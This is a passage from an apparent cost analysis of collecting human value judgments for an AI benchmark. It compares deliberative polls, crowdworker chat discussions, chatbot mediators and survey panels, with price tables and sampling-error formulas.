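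Other polls have a wider gap between the number of questions participants answer and the number of topics they discuss. The 962 Americans who deliberated online about climate and energy in 2021 answered 72 substantive questions, but the Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* lists four small-group topics: greenhouse gases, incentives and regulations, global considerations, and US plans.

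The next Meta forum, in October 2024, brought together nearly 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) gives the forum's two broad questions as how AI agents should provide proactive, personalised experiences and how agents and users should interact. The forum had three sessions. At the 2023 forum's pace, the groups would have discussed nine questions and answered about 28.

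To compare the two counts, suppose each forum cost $300 per participant, the Finnish honorarium plus $60 for recruitment and support. This leaves out salaries, translation and design, so the true totals were higher.

| Forum | Assumed spending | Per question asked | Per question discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $463,500 | $12,200 (38 questions) | $38,600 (12 questions) |
| October 2024 | $270,000 | $9,600 (about 28, extrapolated) | $30,000 (about 9, extrapolated) |

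The lower figure is about a third of the higher one only because the two define a question differently. Both also pool countries that the organisers treated as independent deliberations. For a benchmark that uses a separate label for each country, the cost per discussed question falls to about $9,700 in 2023 and $6,000 in 2024.

These prices are for a label based on the whole sample. A single group's verdict is much cheaper. About 150 groups discussed each question in 2023, so the assumed spending comes to roughly $260 per group verdict.

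Answers to undiscussed questions still have some value. Finnish participants improved even on two factual questions that the information pack didn't cover. For example, the share who could define opioid substitution treatment rose from 29% to 40%. People who have spent a weekend on a subject probably give better-informed answers to related questions than people who haven't. But no group weighed those questions, so a benchmark builder should record the answers as individual judgments made after a discussion. If they counted as deliberated verdicts, the builder could lower the apparent price of each verdict just by adding survey questions.

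Both forums also surveyed a control group of more than 1,000 people who didn't deliberate, so that researchers could tell whether the discussion changed opinions. A benchmark that uses only the final answers doesn't need a control group.

### Open platforms and language-model mediators

Newer software could reduce costs further, though some of it also changes what the organiser is buying. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) presents a free open-source platform that organisers can assemble from ready-made parts. Participants can read background material, answer scaled questions, see how others answered, vote on comments, and answer an AI system's Socratic questions about their opinions. Washington, D.C. began using the platform in city proceedings in July 2025, according to the Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

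The organisers pay no licence fee and don't have to get ten people online at once, so no-shows can't ruin a session. They still pay for recruitment, honoraria, briefings, hosting and the language model. More importantly, the participants never hold a live discussion. Voting on a stranger's comment gives them some exposure to another view, but nobody has to answer another member's objection. Most results from Deliberation.io should therefore be grouped with individual judgments, and comparing their price with that of a group verdict would be misleading.

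Language-model mediators keep the group but take over more of the moderator's role. Gelauff and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Science* by Michael Henry Tessler and others on using AI to help people find common ground. In that design, a model drafts a group statement from the members' written opinions and revises it after they criticise it. This is better suited to helping a committee reach a compromise than to producing a benchmark label. A well-written compromise on the medicine item could hide that four members out of ten would tell the daughter whatever her father wanted, so the group would still need to vote.

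Gelauff and colleagues are cautious about using AI in live discussions and want a person to approve most interventions. They see more promise in having a model draft agendas for experts to check. This is also likely to save more on a benchmark with hundreds of items, since every new item needs a briefing.

Using AI may also put people off taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in a deliberation, such as fact-checking or summarising arguments, and randomly attributed each task to a human or an AI. People were less interested in taking part when an AI did the task, and they expected a lower-quality discussion. The Finnish trial couldn't have measured this effect on recruitment because people volunteered before the organisers allocated them to a format.

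Stated interest is a poor measure of attendance, but we can estimate the cost of an assumed loss. If mentioning AI moderation lost a quarter of the volunteers, organisers would need to send a third more letters, and recruitment would cost $133 per person instead of $100. That increase is tolerable. The effect on who takes part is more worrying, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found a larger penalty among people who see AI as risky. A benchmark of how AI should behave would then under-represent the people most suspicious of AI, and sending more letters wouldn't fix that unless organisers also balanced the sample by attitude to AI.

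### Three prices for a usable verdict

The estimates below assume groups of ten, with each group discussing all the items over four one-hour sessions. One verdict is one group's answers to one discussed item.

The low estimate assumes an event almost as large as the Finnish one, with the same recruitment yield and daily honorarium. It also assumes that salaries are donated, the platform is free, and groups get through six items a session, at about nine minutes each. The central estimate assumes 200 people, paid organisers and four items a session, or nearly 14 minutes each. Neither estimate includes expert panels. The high estimate assumes a small but full Deliberative Poll over two days, with expert speakers, carefully reviewed briefings and three items a session.

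| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 600 | 200 | 100 |
| Items | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| Letters ($45, $100 or $286 each person) | $27,000 | $20,000 | $28,600 |
| Running the lottery | $10,400 | $10,400 | $10,400 |
| Honoraria ($120, $150 or $340 each person) | $72,000 | $30,000 | $34,000 |
| Organisers' salaries | donated | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Supervision and helpdesk | $4,800 | $3,200 | $4,000 |
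| Briefings ($75, $300 or $1,500 an item) | $1,800 | $4,800 | $18,000 |
| Expert speakers | – | – | $8,500 |
| Platform | – | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$116,000** | **$112,400** | **$150,500** |
| Usable share | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Usable verdicts | 1,296 | 256 | 72 |
| **Cost per usable verdict** | **$90** | **$440** | **$2,100** |

The usable shares are guesses based on attendance. In Finland, 266 people entered at least one automated room and 237 (89%) counted as participants. But people in the October 2023 Meta forum averaged about two of their 3.8 scheduled hours in the rooms. Some rooms may have finished early, and some people must have missed sessions. A builder should set a minimum number of members who must be present for a verdict to count. A higher minimum will lower the usable share.

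Recruitment has a large effect on the central price, which would rise from $440 to about $580 with Central Finland's yield. Adding a room of ten to the central event would cost about $2,500 in letters and honoraria and produce nearly 13 usable verdicts, so each additional verdict would cost about $200.

Automated moderation saves a modest amount at this size. Human moderators, at the invented price of $150 a session from the first section, would add $12,000 to the cost of the central event and raise the cost per verdict by 11%. In the low estimate, with 60 rooms, they would raise it by 31%. A builder running 20 rooms might reasonably pay for human moderators, given how much more satisfied the Finnish participants were with them.

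A verdict costs an estimated $440 online and $12,000 from a citizens' jury, mostly because the jury's agenda allots more participant time to each question. An hour of one participant's time costs about $140 in both central estimates. A jury of 25 people spends three hours on each question, or 75 person-hours, while the online event spends 2.5 person-hours on each verdict.

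## Pricing a verdict from small groups of paid crowdworkers

The cheapest way to get people to deliberate is to hire two or three crowdworkers who disagree about an item, let them argue by text for a few minutes, and then ask each of them again. This requires no letters to households and no lottery. Paying the whole group can cost less than the letters needed to recruit one participant in the Finnish panels. However, the discussion is short and involves very few people, who may not resemble any population.

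The conversions below assume that US prices have risen by about 38% since 2016, 32% since 2018, 9% since 2023 and 3% since 2025.

### How the discussion works

Suppose three workers answer the medicine item alone. Two choose "yes" and the third chooses "only if he agrees". Because their answers differ, software puts them in a chat room, shows them one another's answers and asks them to explain. One worker might say that a missed heart pill could kill the man. Another might reply that the man will switch the assistant off once he learns it reports on him. After a few minutes each worker answers again in private and may keep the original answer, and these three final answers are the group's verdict.

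Researchers usually pay for each step separately. They might pay a dollar for training, a few cents for the first answer, more for the discussion and a bonus for staying to the end. They have to buy first answers for every item to find the ones people disagree on, but they pay for discussion only on those items.

### From written arguments to live chat

Early versions had no live discussion. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) paid workers $0.05 ($0.07 in 2026 prices) for each of three short tasks: answering a question, justifying the answer, and reconsidering it after reading another worker's counter-argument. The questions asked whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place, and they had correct answers under an official set of rules.

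Workers who only answered were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who also justified their answers and reconsidered them after reading a counter-argument. More than half of that gain appeared before anyone read a counter-argument, since workers who had to justify their answers started at 66%. When Drapeau and colleagues kept only the workers who wrote more complex justifications and pooled their answers, accuracy reached 84%, compared with 64% for the best method of pooling answers from workers who saw no arguments.

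Arguments also misled workers in an early prototype, where almost as many switched away from a correct answer after reading a bad argument as switched to one after reading a good argument. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers, but the share of changes that were correct did not differ significantly. Value items have no answer key for catching persuasive but bad arguments, so whoever writes the arguments could shape the label without anyone noticing.

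*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a similar one-shot design for moral questions. Participants gave a first verdict on each of two real-life dilemmas drawn from a set of 135. Most then saw how divided or how certain other people were, and everyone gave a final verdict. As in MicroTalk, participants could not reply to each other, so the results count as individual judgments, like those from Deliberation.io.

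*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) paired workers who had given opposing answers and let them chat until either one ended the discussion. Each worker received $0.50 ($0.66) per discussion, compared with $0.05 ($0.07) for reconsidering an answer once without discussion, as in MicroTalk. A discussion took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, and a reconsideration took 14. On sentences like those in MicroTalk, discussion raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points and reconsideration raised it by 6.8, although only 38 workers discussed and 12 reconsidered.

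A discussion cost more than the $0.50, because it took two workers and both needed training. Chen and colleagues collected 147 discussions of these sentences. They paid $147 for the discussions, about $42 for starting and training, and about $30 for first answers with justifications. That is roughly $1.50 ($2.00) per discussion, not counting anyone who failed the training.

Live chat also works better for items with several possible answers. In a word game with seven to ten options, discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 67% to 99%. A written counter-argument would have had to rebut every other option, whereas a worker in a live chat only has to address the answer her partner gave. The medicine item has only three permitted answers, but people can choose each one for many different reasons. Chen and colleagues advise saving discussion for the most difficult work, such as building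 hard test sets, and a benchmark of contested value questions fits that description.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) came closer to values by asking how toxic online comments were, and they also used a word-similarity task. For every ten items, they paid four workers $20 ($21.80) each for an hour of ten discussions and ten ratings, or $8 ($8.70) per item. The workers talked in groups of two or three, so each discussion cost $4 to $6 ($4.40 to $6.50).

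These groups had to write a guideline, such as that criticising a policy is not toxic, to prevent similar disagreements. New workers then rated the items using the guidelines. Disagreement fell by 11% for the most disputed tenth of the comments and by 22% for the most disputed tenth of the word pairs. Across all items, disagreement did not improve significantly, and the average rose slightly. A builder can therefore spend less by paying for discussion of only the most disputed items. With 100 items, discussing the ten most disputed would cost $80 instead of $800, plus the first round of ratings. For the comments, that round used five workers per item at about $0.70 each, or $3.50 ($3.80) per item.

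### A worked example with 316 workers

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) give enough detail in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* to work out the price of a usable discussion. They hired 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdwork platform, for two tasks: judging whether a sentence linked a person to a place, and judging whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, which is more a matter of opinion.

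The work had four stages of about 15 minutes, starting an hour apart:

- **Stage A:** Each worker classified ten texts alone. The software then formed groups of three with exactly one dissenter.
- **Stage B:** Group members explained their answers in a chat.
- **Stage C:** They discussed the text again, and each then chose a final answer in private. They could also call the disagreement "irresolvable".
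- **Stage D:** They saw one another's final answers and commented on the outcome.

Workers earned $1 ($1.32) per stage and a $2 ($2.64) bonus for completing all four. Of the 316, 78.2% finished. The published dropout rates give the total pay:

| Last stage completed | Workers | Pay each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | $1 | $42 |
| B | 12 | $2 | $24 |
| C | 15 | $3 | $45 |
| D | 247 | $6 | $1,482 |
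| **All** | **316** | | **$1,593** |

The software formed 418 groups, so each cost $3.80 ($5.00). Schaekermann and colleagues excluded 110 because too few members stayed or the dissenter had left, which raises the cost to **$5.17 ($6.80)** for each of the 308 usable discussions.

This leaves out the platform's fee and a further $0.50 bonus for each discussion that ended in agreement. If all three members received it, each agreement cost another $1.50 ($2.00). A value benchmark should drop the bonus, since it would pay people to hide their disagreements.

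The pay was also low, at about $6 an hour. At $15 an hour in 2026, the same usable discussion would cost **about $13**. If the platform's fee is a quarter of the total bill, as it was in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, the cost rises to about $17.

Much of this money paid for work other than discussion. The 418 groups had 1,254 seats, or about four per worker, while each worker had ten slots in every stage. The researchers filled the remaining slots with extra classification tasks so that nobody could avoid work by agreeing in stage A. With a disputed text in every slot, pay would have fallen to about $2 ($2.70) per usable discussion. But ten texts in a 15-minute stage would leave 90 seconds for each, barely enough to read a message and type a reply.

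On sentences with a known answer, workers who discussed them became more accurate than workers who reconsidered without discussion, including those who learned that others disagreed. The comparison groups were small, with 26 and 24 workers. In 136 groups that began split two to one, the original majority prevailed about half the time, so it didn't just wear down the dissenter.

### Waiting, dropout and missing dissenters

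A live discussion needs people to be free at the same time, and someone has to pay them while they wait. Drapeau and colleagues put off live discussion for this reason, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of their higher cost to it. At $15 an hour each, three people waiting cost $0.75 a minute. Waiting appears in the logs as long gaps before the first message or between replies. In Cicero, the standard deviation of discussion time was 235 seconds, more than the average, so some discussions must have lasted several times as long as others.

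Schaekermann and colleagues reduced waiting by starting each stage on the hour. They emailed workers five minutes beforehand and gave them three minutes to join. After stage A, 13% of the workers did not return, probably in part because of the fixed times. Chen and Zhang had a person watch a dashboard and match workers by hand, which means paying for that person's time.

About 83% of Schaekermann and colleagues' workers completed both discussion stages, but only 206 of 418 groups (49%) kept all three members. If workers had dropped out independently of one another, 57% of groups would have stayed complete. Another 102 groups were down to two people who disagreed, and the researchers counted those as usable. A builder who required all three members would pay $7.73 ($10.20) per usable discussion instead of $5.17.

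A group that loses its dissenter is harder to spot, because the two people left agree with each other and their final answers look like a consensus reached through discussion. The builder can catch this only by keeping everyone's first answer and checking who was still there at the end.

Recruiters cannot always find a dissenter for every group. For *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team recruited 1,465 people on Prolific to discuss US policies in groups of three. The team tried to put a supporter and an opponent in every group, but opinion among the recruits was too lopsided on two of the three policies. The groups were one-sided in 17% of discussions about police use of live facial recognition and 53% of those about ending federal funding of public broadcasting. Discarding the one-sided groups would more than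 double the price of a verdict on public broadcasting, while keeping them would mean paying for discussions between people who already agreed.

### Replacing the group with a chatbot

In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) gave each worker only one discussion partner, a chatbot, which is always available and never drops out. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, and was instructed to ask Socratic questions and not to add its own knowledge. Each of the 133 workers classified one sarcasm text and one person-and-place sentence from Schaekermann and colleagues' data, discussed both with the chatbot, and then classified them again.

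Each worker received $5 ($5.15) for a session that took 20.5 minutes on average. Each judged two items, so a judgment cost $2.50 ($2.60). The total was $665 for 80 items, or about $8.30 ($8.60) per item, and each item received three or four judgments.

Khadar and colleagues compared their results with the earlier human discussions:

| | With the chatbot | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, person-and-place sentences | 23.9% | 7.6% |
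| Changed answers, sarcasm | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Correct before discussion | 53.5% | 47.2% |
| Correct after discussion | 64.8% | 48.9% |

The accuracy figures, which cover 21 sentences with known answers, favor the chatbot, but the comparison is unfair to the human groups. Their column includes texts that nobody discussed because the workers already agreed, which lowers both the rate of change and the gain in accuracy. The chatbot's gain is also based on only 71 judgments, of which 38 were correct before the conversation and 46 after.

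Some of the gain may not have come from better reasoning, either. The workers' most common mistake was to see a relation that the sentence didn't support. When the chatbot misrepresented the task, it most often insisted that a relation be stated outright, which would push workers towards "not expressed" whether or not they had thought it through. Khadar and colleagues say the chatbot corrected misunderstandings more often than it caused them. Still, because most errors were in the opposite direction, that push could have improved accuracy by itself, and its effect is hard to tell apart from that of careful reflection.

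On the sarcasm task, which was more subjective, only 8 of 130 answers changed, and the difference from the human groups was not statistically significant. The strongest result therefore comes from the task that least resembles a value question.

None of this is a deliberated verdict as defined here, because the workers never spoke to one another. Khadar and colleagues' reservations suggest that this difference matters. They say that workers had less need to compromise than with other humans, because they could always persuade the chatbot or ignore it. One worker called it "an echo chamber". At other times the chatbot was too forceful, and it told one worker which label was more accurate. The researchers also warn that language models lean towards majority views, so a worker may never hear an unusual objection that another person would have raised. They recommend using chatbots alongside live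 human discussion.

The risk of steering is greater for values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to move 53 people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgments, and it succeeded. Khadar and colleagues did not instruct their chatbot to persuade, but a badly worded prompt could have a similar effect by accident. The $2.60 buys an individual judgment that somebody has questioned, so the builder should compare it with the price of a judgment from a worker who answers alone.

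A chatbot may be more useful before a group discussion. Li and colleagues had some participants spend seven minutes with one that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. These participants' groups then scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups who had watched an unrelated video, though the language model behind the chatbot also scored the discussions. At $20 an hour per person, those seven minutes add $7 to the cost of a group of three.

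Some workers also use their own chatbots. Khadar and colleagues disqualified workers they caught pasting in text from outside models, based on replies that sounded generated and answers that arrived faster than anyone could type. Chen and colleagues had already disabled copy and paste in some tasks to stop cheating, although a worker can still retype a chatbot's answer. In a live group, the other members also spend paid time arguing with the chatbot and may change their answers because of it.

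### Value items take longer

Most of these discussions were about language, and the person-and-place sentences came with rules that workers could cite to settle an argument. In Cicero, workers used the researchers' short names for the rules in 70% of discussions about those sentences. Workers have no such rules for deciding whether a man's privacy outweighs his daughter's worry. Schaekermann and colleagues also found that groups were less likely to reach agreement when members attributed their dispute to a subjective case or a fuzzy definition. Both descriptions fit the medicine item well.

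In *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 51 South Korean students discussed five dilemmas about household robots in groups of three. One dilemma was whether to let a robot collect private data around the clock in exchange for an upgrade. The groups met face to face and had to reach a joint answer. Each discussion lasted between 10 and 20 minutes, several times as long as the average in Cicero. Personal experience, emotional arguments and open admissions of ambiguity were associated with better discussions. These take time to express, and a worker with 90 seconds to type will probably leave them out.

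Kim and colleagues paid each student 50,000 won (about $36) and got 83 usable discussions, at about $22 per discussion. Li and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions averaging half an hour, plus a $2 bonus for each participant in the most active quarter. Each session covered one policy and included reading, surveys and a seven-minute activity. Of the 1,465 recruits, 1,173 formed 391 complete groups. A complete group therefore cost about $31.50 if only its members received full pay, or $39 if every recruit did.

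| Study | Group size | Subject | Pay per usable discussion (2026 US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 2 | Meaning of a sentence | 2.00 |
| Chen and Zhang | 2–3 | Toxicity, word similarity | 4.40–6.50 |
| Schaekermann and colleagues | 3 | Sarcasm, meaning of a sentence | 6.80 |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 | Dilemmas about robots | 22 |
| Li and colleagues | 3 | US policy | 31.50–39 |

Hourly pay explains part of the difference, since workers earned only about $7 an hour in Cicero and about $6 in Schaekermann and colleagues' study. But Chen and Zhang paid at least as much per hour as Li and colleagues and still got discussions for a fraction of the price, because they fitted ten into an hour. A planner who budgets for value items at Cicero's price will almost certainly run out of money or get discussions too short to be useful.

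### Low, central and high prices

The estimates below assume five groups per item and a platform fee equal to a third of worker pay. Staff time costs $50 an hour, as it did for the online events. The numbers of items and staff hours are invented.

The low estimate assumes a Cicero-style chat between two people, items that need no briefing, and donated staff time. Each person is paid for six minutes, which cover the first answer, a short discussion and a share of the training. The central estimate assumes that groups of three spend about ten minutes discussing each item and five reading and answering, and it uses Schaekermann and colleagues' usable share. The high estimate assumes a separate half-hour session for each item at Li and colleagues' full price. It also assumes that opinion on every item is as lopsided as on public broadcasting and that the builder rejects groups without a dissenter.

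| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Paid minutes per person per item | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| Hourly pay | $15 | $20 | $20 |
| Items | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Groups | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Worker pay | $3,000 | $7,500 | $9,750 |
| Platform fee | $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,250 |
| Briefings (none, $75 or $300 an item) | – | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| Staff time (donated, 200 or 400 hours) | – | $10,000 | $20,000 |
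| **Total** | **$4,000** | **$27,500** | **$48,000** |
| Usable share | 90% | 74% | 47% |
| Usable verdicts | 900 | 370 | 118 |
| **Cost per usable verdict** | **$4.40** | **$74** | **$410** |

The central price is about a sixth of the $440 for a verdict from an online event with automated moderation. Of the roughly $365 saved on each verdict, about $150 comes from lower staff costs, $110 from cheaper recruitment and nearly $100 from lower payments to participants, who spend a combined 45 minutes on a verdict instead of two and a half hours. But the crowdworker verdict comes from three people who happened to be on the platform, rather than ten drawn by lottery.

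Worker pay makes up about a quarter of the central budget, and briefings and staff time make up nearly two thirds. Cutting pay from $20 to $15 an hour would save about $7 per verdict, which may not justify the risk of more dropout. Once the builder has paid for briefings and staff time, another usable verdict on an existing item costs about $27.

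## Pricing independent judgments from crowdworkers and survey panels

A crowdworker who answers the medicine item alone doesn't have to wait for a partner, and nobody throws her answer away because someone else left the chat. The price of her judgment follows from a short formula:

> **cost per usable judgment** = hourly pay × hours per item × (1 + platform fee) ÷ share of judgments kept

Suppose an item takes one minute, including a share of the time spent on instructions and attention checks. At $12 an hour, the worker earns $0.20. A platform fee of a third of that pay raises the cost to $0.27, and discarding 15% of the judgments raises the cost of each one kept to $0.31. A label from five workers then costs $1.57, excluding staff time.

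Workers in Khadar and colleagues' study discussed each item with a chatbot and earned $2.60 per judgment, 13 times the $0.20 here. At $0.31 per judgment, collecting as many moral judgments as the Commonsense Norm Bank contains (1.7 million) would cost about $530,000 today, or a third of that if each judgment took 20 seconds.

### Platform rules and fees

Prolific requires researchers to pay at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12, according to its *What is your pricing?*. CloudResearch, which owns Prolific's main rival, Connect, sets a minimum of $7.50 and suggests $10 for fast data collection.

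| Platform | Minimum hourly pay | Suggested hourly pay | Fee for academics and non-profits | Fee for others | Cost of an hour at suggested pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | $8.00 | $12.00 | 33.3% | 42.9% | $16.00 or $17.14 |
| Connect | $7.50 | $10.00 | 25% | 40% | $12.50 or $14.00 |

An AI company pays a higher platform fee than a university, so its labels cost 7% more on Prolific and 12% more on Connect. Prolific also charges its fee on bonuses. It charges nothing for people who quit or run out of time, so most of the wasted spending goes to people who finish the task but answer carelessly.

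Many older studies, including the one by Schaekermann and colleagues, used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026). Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists its last fee as 20% of pay, plus another 20% for tasks that ten or more workers answered. A label from five workers therefore incurred only the 20% fee, and paying the same wages through Prolific now costs an academic 11% more in total. Wages have probably risen by more than 11%, since many older tasks paid less than Prolific allows.

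### What discarded workers add

The share of judgments kept is the hardest part of the formula to predict. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* includes unusually detailed figures for it. Crowdworkers read Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Each of the 41 workers labelled 48 comments in about an hour and was paid £15 ($20).

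According to the study, workers were paid $40.98 per 100 examples. Only 18 of the 41 workers remained after exclusions, so the cost per 100 usable examples was $40.98 × 41 ÷ 18, or $93.33. Seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes received 30 Swiss francs each for the same number of comments, or $68.75 per 100. The study concludes that carefully recruited students were cheaper per usable example.

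That conclusion depends on how the study defines "usable". The researcher first removed everyone who scored below chance on four attention-check comments, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. Twenty of the 48 crowdworkers and students remained after both steps, so about 40 must have passed the attention checks. Most of the people removed had therefore passed but were less accurate than the others who passed. If the researcher had removed only the eight or so who failed, the crowdworkers' cost would have been about $50 per 100 usable examples.

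The $68.75 for students has not been adjusted in the same way, although only two of the seven made the final group. The same adjustment would raise it to about $240. Seven students are too few for a reliable estimate, since one more in the final group would lower the figure to about $160, but the evidence doesn't show that students are the cheaper choice. The £15 paid to crowdworkers for 48 comments already comes to about $41 per 100, so the crowdworker figures also leave out Prolific's fee. Adding the academic fee raises the $40.98 to about $55 and the $93.33 to about $124.

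A value benchmark can't use the top-half rule, because the medicine item has no answer key. Selecting workers by how often they agree with the majority would remove people with unusual opinions and make contested items look settled. The benchmark can still use checks with a definite answer, such as asking what the man has stopped taking, but they need to be stricter than the pronoun study's. Workers there passed with two of four checks right, and someone clicking at random among three answers would do at least that well 41% of the time. Adding checks would raise the cost, and the four checks among 48 comments already took up about a twelfth of the paid work.

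It may also be better to keep most of the workers and pool their answers. A majority vote among all 48 people was right 86.2% of the time, compared with an average of 78.5% for the 20 selected individuals. A benchmark records a pooled answer anyway, so some careless workers reduce its accuracy less than the discard rate would lead one to expect. Paying extra for self-declared expertise also seems not worth the money, since crowdworkers who reported skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't.

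For value items, 85% seems a reasonable share to plan for, close to the five in six who passed the pronoun study's checks.

### Whether five workers are enough

Five workers can easily produce a majority that most other workers would reject. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) give the calculation in *Minority Reports*. Suppose an item has two permitted answers and φ is the share of all workers who would choose the less popular one. If *n* workers answer, and *n* is odd, then:

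> **chance that the less popular answer wins** = the sum, for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) × φ^*k* × (1 − φ)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* workers from *n*. The chance falls as the builder adds workers, but it falls slowly when opinion is close:

| Workers | Cost at $0.31 each | Opinion divides 80–20 | Opinion divides 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.94 | 10% | 35% |
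| 5 | $1.57 | 6% | 32% |
| 15 | $4.71 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 65 | $20.39 | almost 0% | 5% |

Three workers are enough for an item like "Is it acceptable to steal a neighbour's medicine for fun?" If opinion on an item divided 60–40, five workers would get the majority wrong about a third of the time. A builder can save money by starting with five workers and buying more judgments only where they disagree, although five workers will sometimes agree by chance on an item that divides other people.

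Liao and colleagues propose a different way to save money. Their software predicts which workers will disagree with the majority on a task and cancels those assignments in advance. In simulations on image labels, it removed 35% of the repeated judgments while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority labels. This makes sense for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian. On a value item, it would exclude people likely to dissent, so the recorded distribution would be wrong even if the majority answer stayed the same.

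They also found that workers were more likely to disagree with the majority as their shift went on, which suggests fatigue. This finding carries over better, because moral scenarios are at least as tiring to label as pictures of traffic. Several short sessions are therefore probably better than one long one, even though each new worker has to read the instructions.

### Why a survey needs hundreds of judgments

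A survey label is meant to show what share of a population would give each answer, and even 65 judgments are too few for that. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* people answers "yes", the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is widest when *p* is one half, where it equals 0.98/√*n*, or roughly 1/√*n*.

The margin is about 3 points either way with 1,000 respondents, 10 points with 100, and 44 points with five, so the five crowdworkers' answers reveal almost nothing about the share. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. Survey firms tend to sell samples of 1,000 or 2,000 because cutting the margin from 3 points to 1.5 would take 4,000 interviews.

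Items with three permitted answers need more care. Suppose 45% of respondents to the medicine item choose "yes", 35% choose "only if he agrees" and 20% choose "no". With 1,000 respondents, the 10-point lead for "yes" has a margin of error of 5.5 points, so "yes" is almost certainly the most popular answer. With 200 respondents, the margin is 12 points and the order of the top two is uncertain.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. Survey firms also weight their data, counting some people more than others to match the population, and this widens the margin of error. If weighting makes 1,000 people only as informative as 700, the margin is 3.7 points.

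A larger problem is that the people who answer may not represent the population. Members of an *opt-in panel*, unlike those of a probability panel, volunteer to join, often after seeing an advertisement. In *The Price of Precision*, Ivanovska, Vehovar and colleagues (2025) cite a comparison by Mercer and Lau in which opt-in samples differed from reliable outside figures by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and probability panels by 2.6. Buying more opt-in respondents doesn't remove that kind of error. Outside figures exist only for facts and behaviour, so nobody knows how large the error is on the medicine item.

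### What survey firms charge

The cheapest way to buy a few survey questions is an *omnibus survey*, in which several clients share one questionnaire and each pays only for its own questions. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs one every two weeks on its probability panel, AmeriSpeak. It charges $1,000 a question for the first five, $850 for the next five and $750 after that, with a minimum of three questions. RAND's *Omnibus Surveys FAQ* lists a price of $2,000 a question on its American Life Panel, with twice as many respondents as NORC's. For an opt-in panel, YouGov's *US Omnibus Surveys* lists a $300 entry fee plus $500 a question. YouGov also sells a more expensive public affairs survey, at $1,500 for set-up plus $600 for each single-answer question.

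| Survey | Panel | Respondents | Medicine item alone | Ten items, price each | Price per judgment, ten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC | Probability | 1,000 | $3,000 | $925 | $0.93 |
| RAND | Probability | 2,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $1.00 |
| YouGov omnibus | Opt-in | 1,000 | $800 | $530 | $0.53 |
| YouGov public affairs | Opt-in | 1,000 | $2,100 | $750 | $0.75 |

The prices for the medicine item alone reflect the firms' minimum charges, so a builder who buys from NORC or RAND could ask one or two more questions for the same price. For ten items, NORC's probability panel costs 1.75 times as much as YouGov's omnibus. If the average errors in Mercer and Lau's comparison apply, that is a fair price for cutting the error by more than half.

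These prices are for short questions, which RAND wants to take no more than about 20 seconds each. The 27-word medicine item would fit that limit, but not with a paragraph of background. RAND prices complex questions separately. A survey label at list price therefore covers only a bare scenario, and respondents will fill in the missing details themselves.

The answer format also affects the price. Lion Poll's *Per-Question Costs*, from Penn State, lists $1,500 for a single-answer question and $4,000 for one in which respondents can tick any of up to ten options. RAND owns the answers it collects and gives the client exclusive access for a year, so anyone who wants to publish individual judgments with a benchmark should agree on publication with RAND before paying.

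A survey priced by the minute makes more sense for longer items. In 2025 the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey, offered research teams ten minutes of their own questions with 1,000 people for $14,000 ($14,400), according to its *About & Methodology*. YouGov ran the survey, choosing members of its opt-in panel to match a random sample. Ten minutes is enough for 30 short questions at about $480 each, or ten one-minute scenarios at $1,440 each. Each additional respondent cost $11 ($11.30), compared with an average of $14 for the first 1,000, because the set-up was already paid for.

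A builder can also run the survey herself. Prolific supplies representative samples for its standard fee, and 1,000 usable judgments at $0.31 each cost about $310. If the item takes only 20 seconds, as RAND requires, the cost is about $105, a fifth of YouGov's price. She would have to program the survey, check the answers and weight the results, and even a representative sample on Prolific consists of volunteers.

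### Face-to-face interviews

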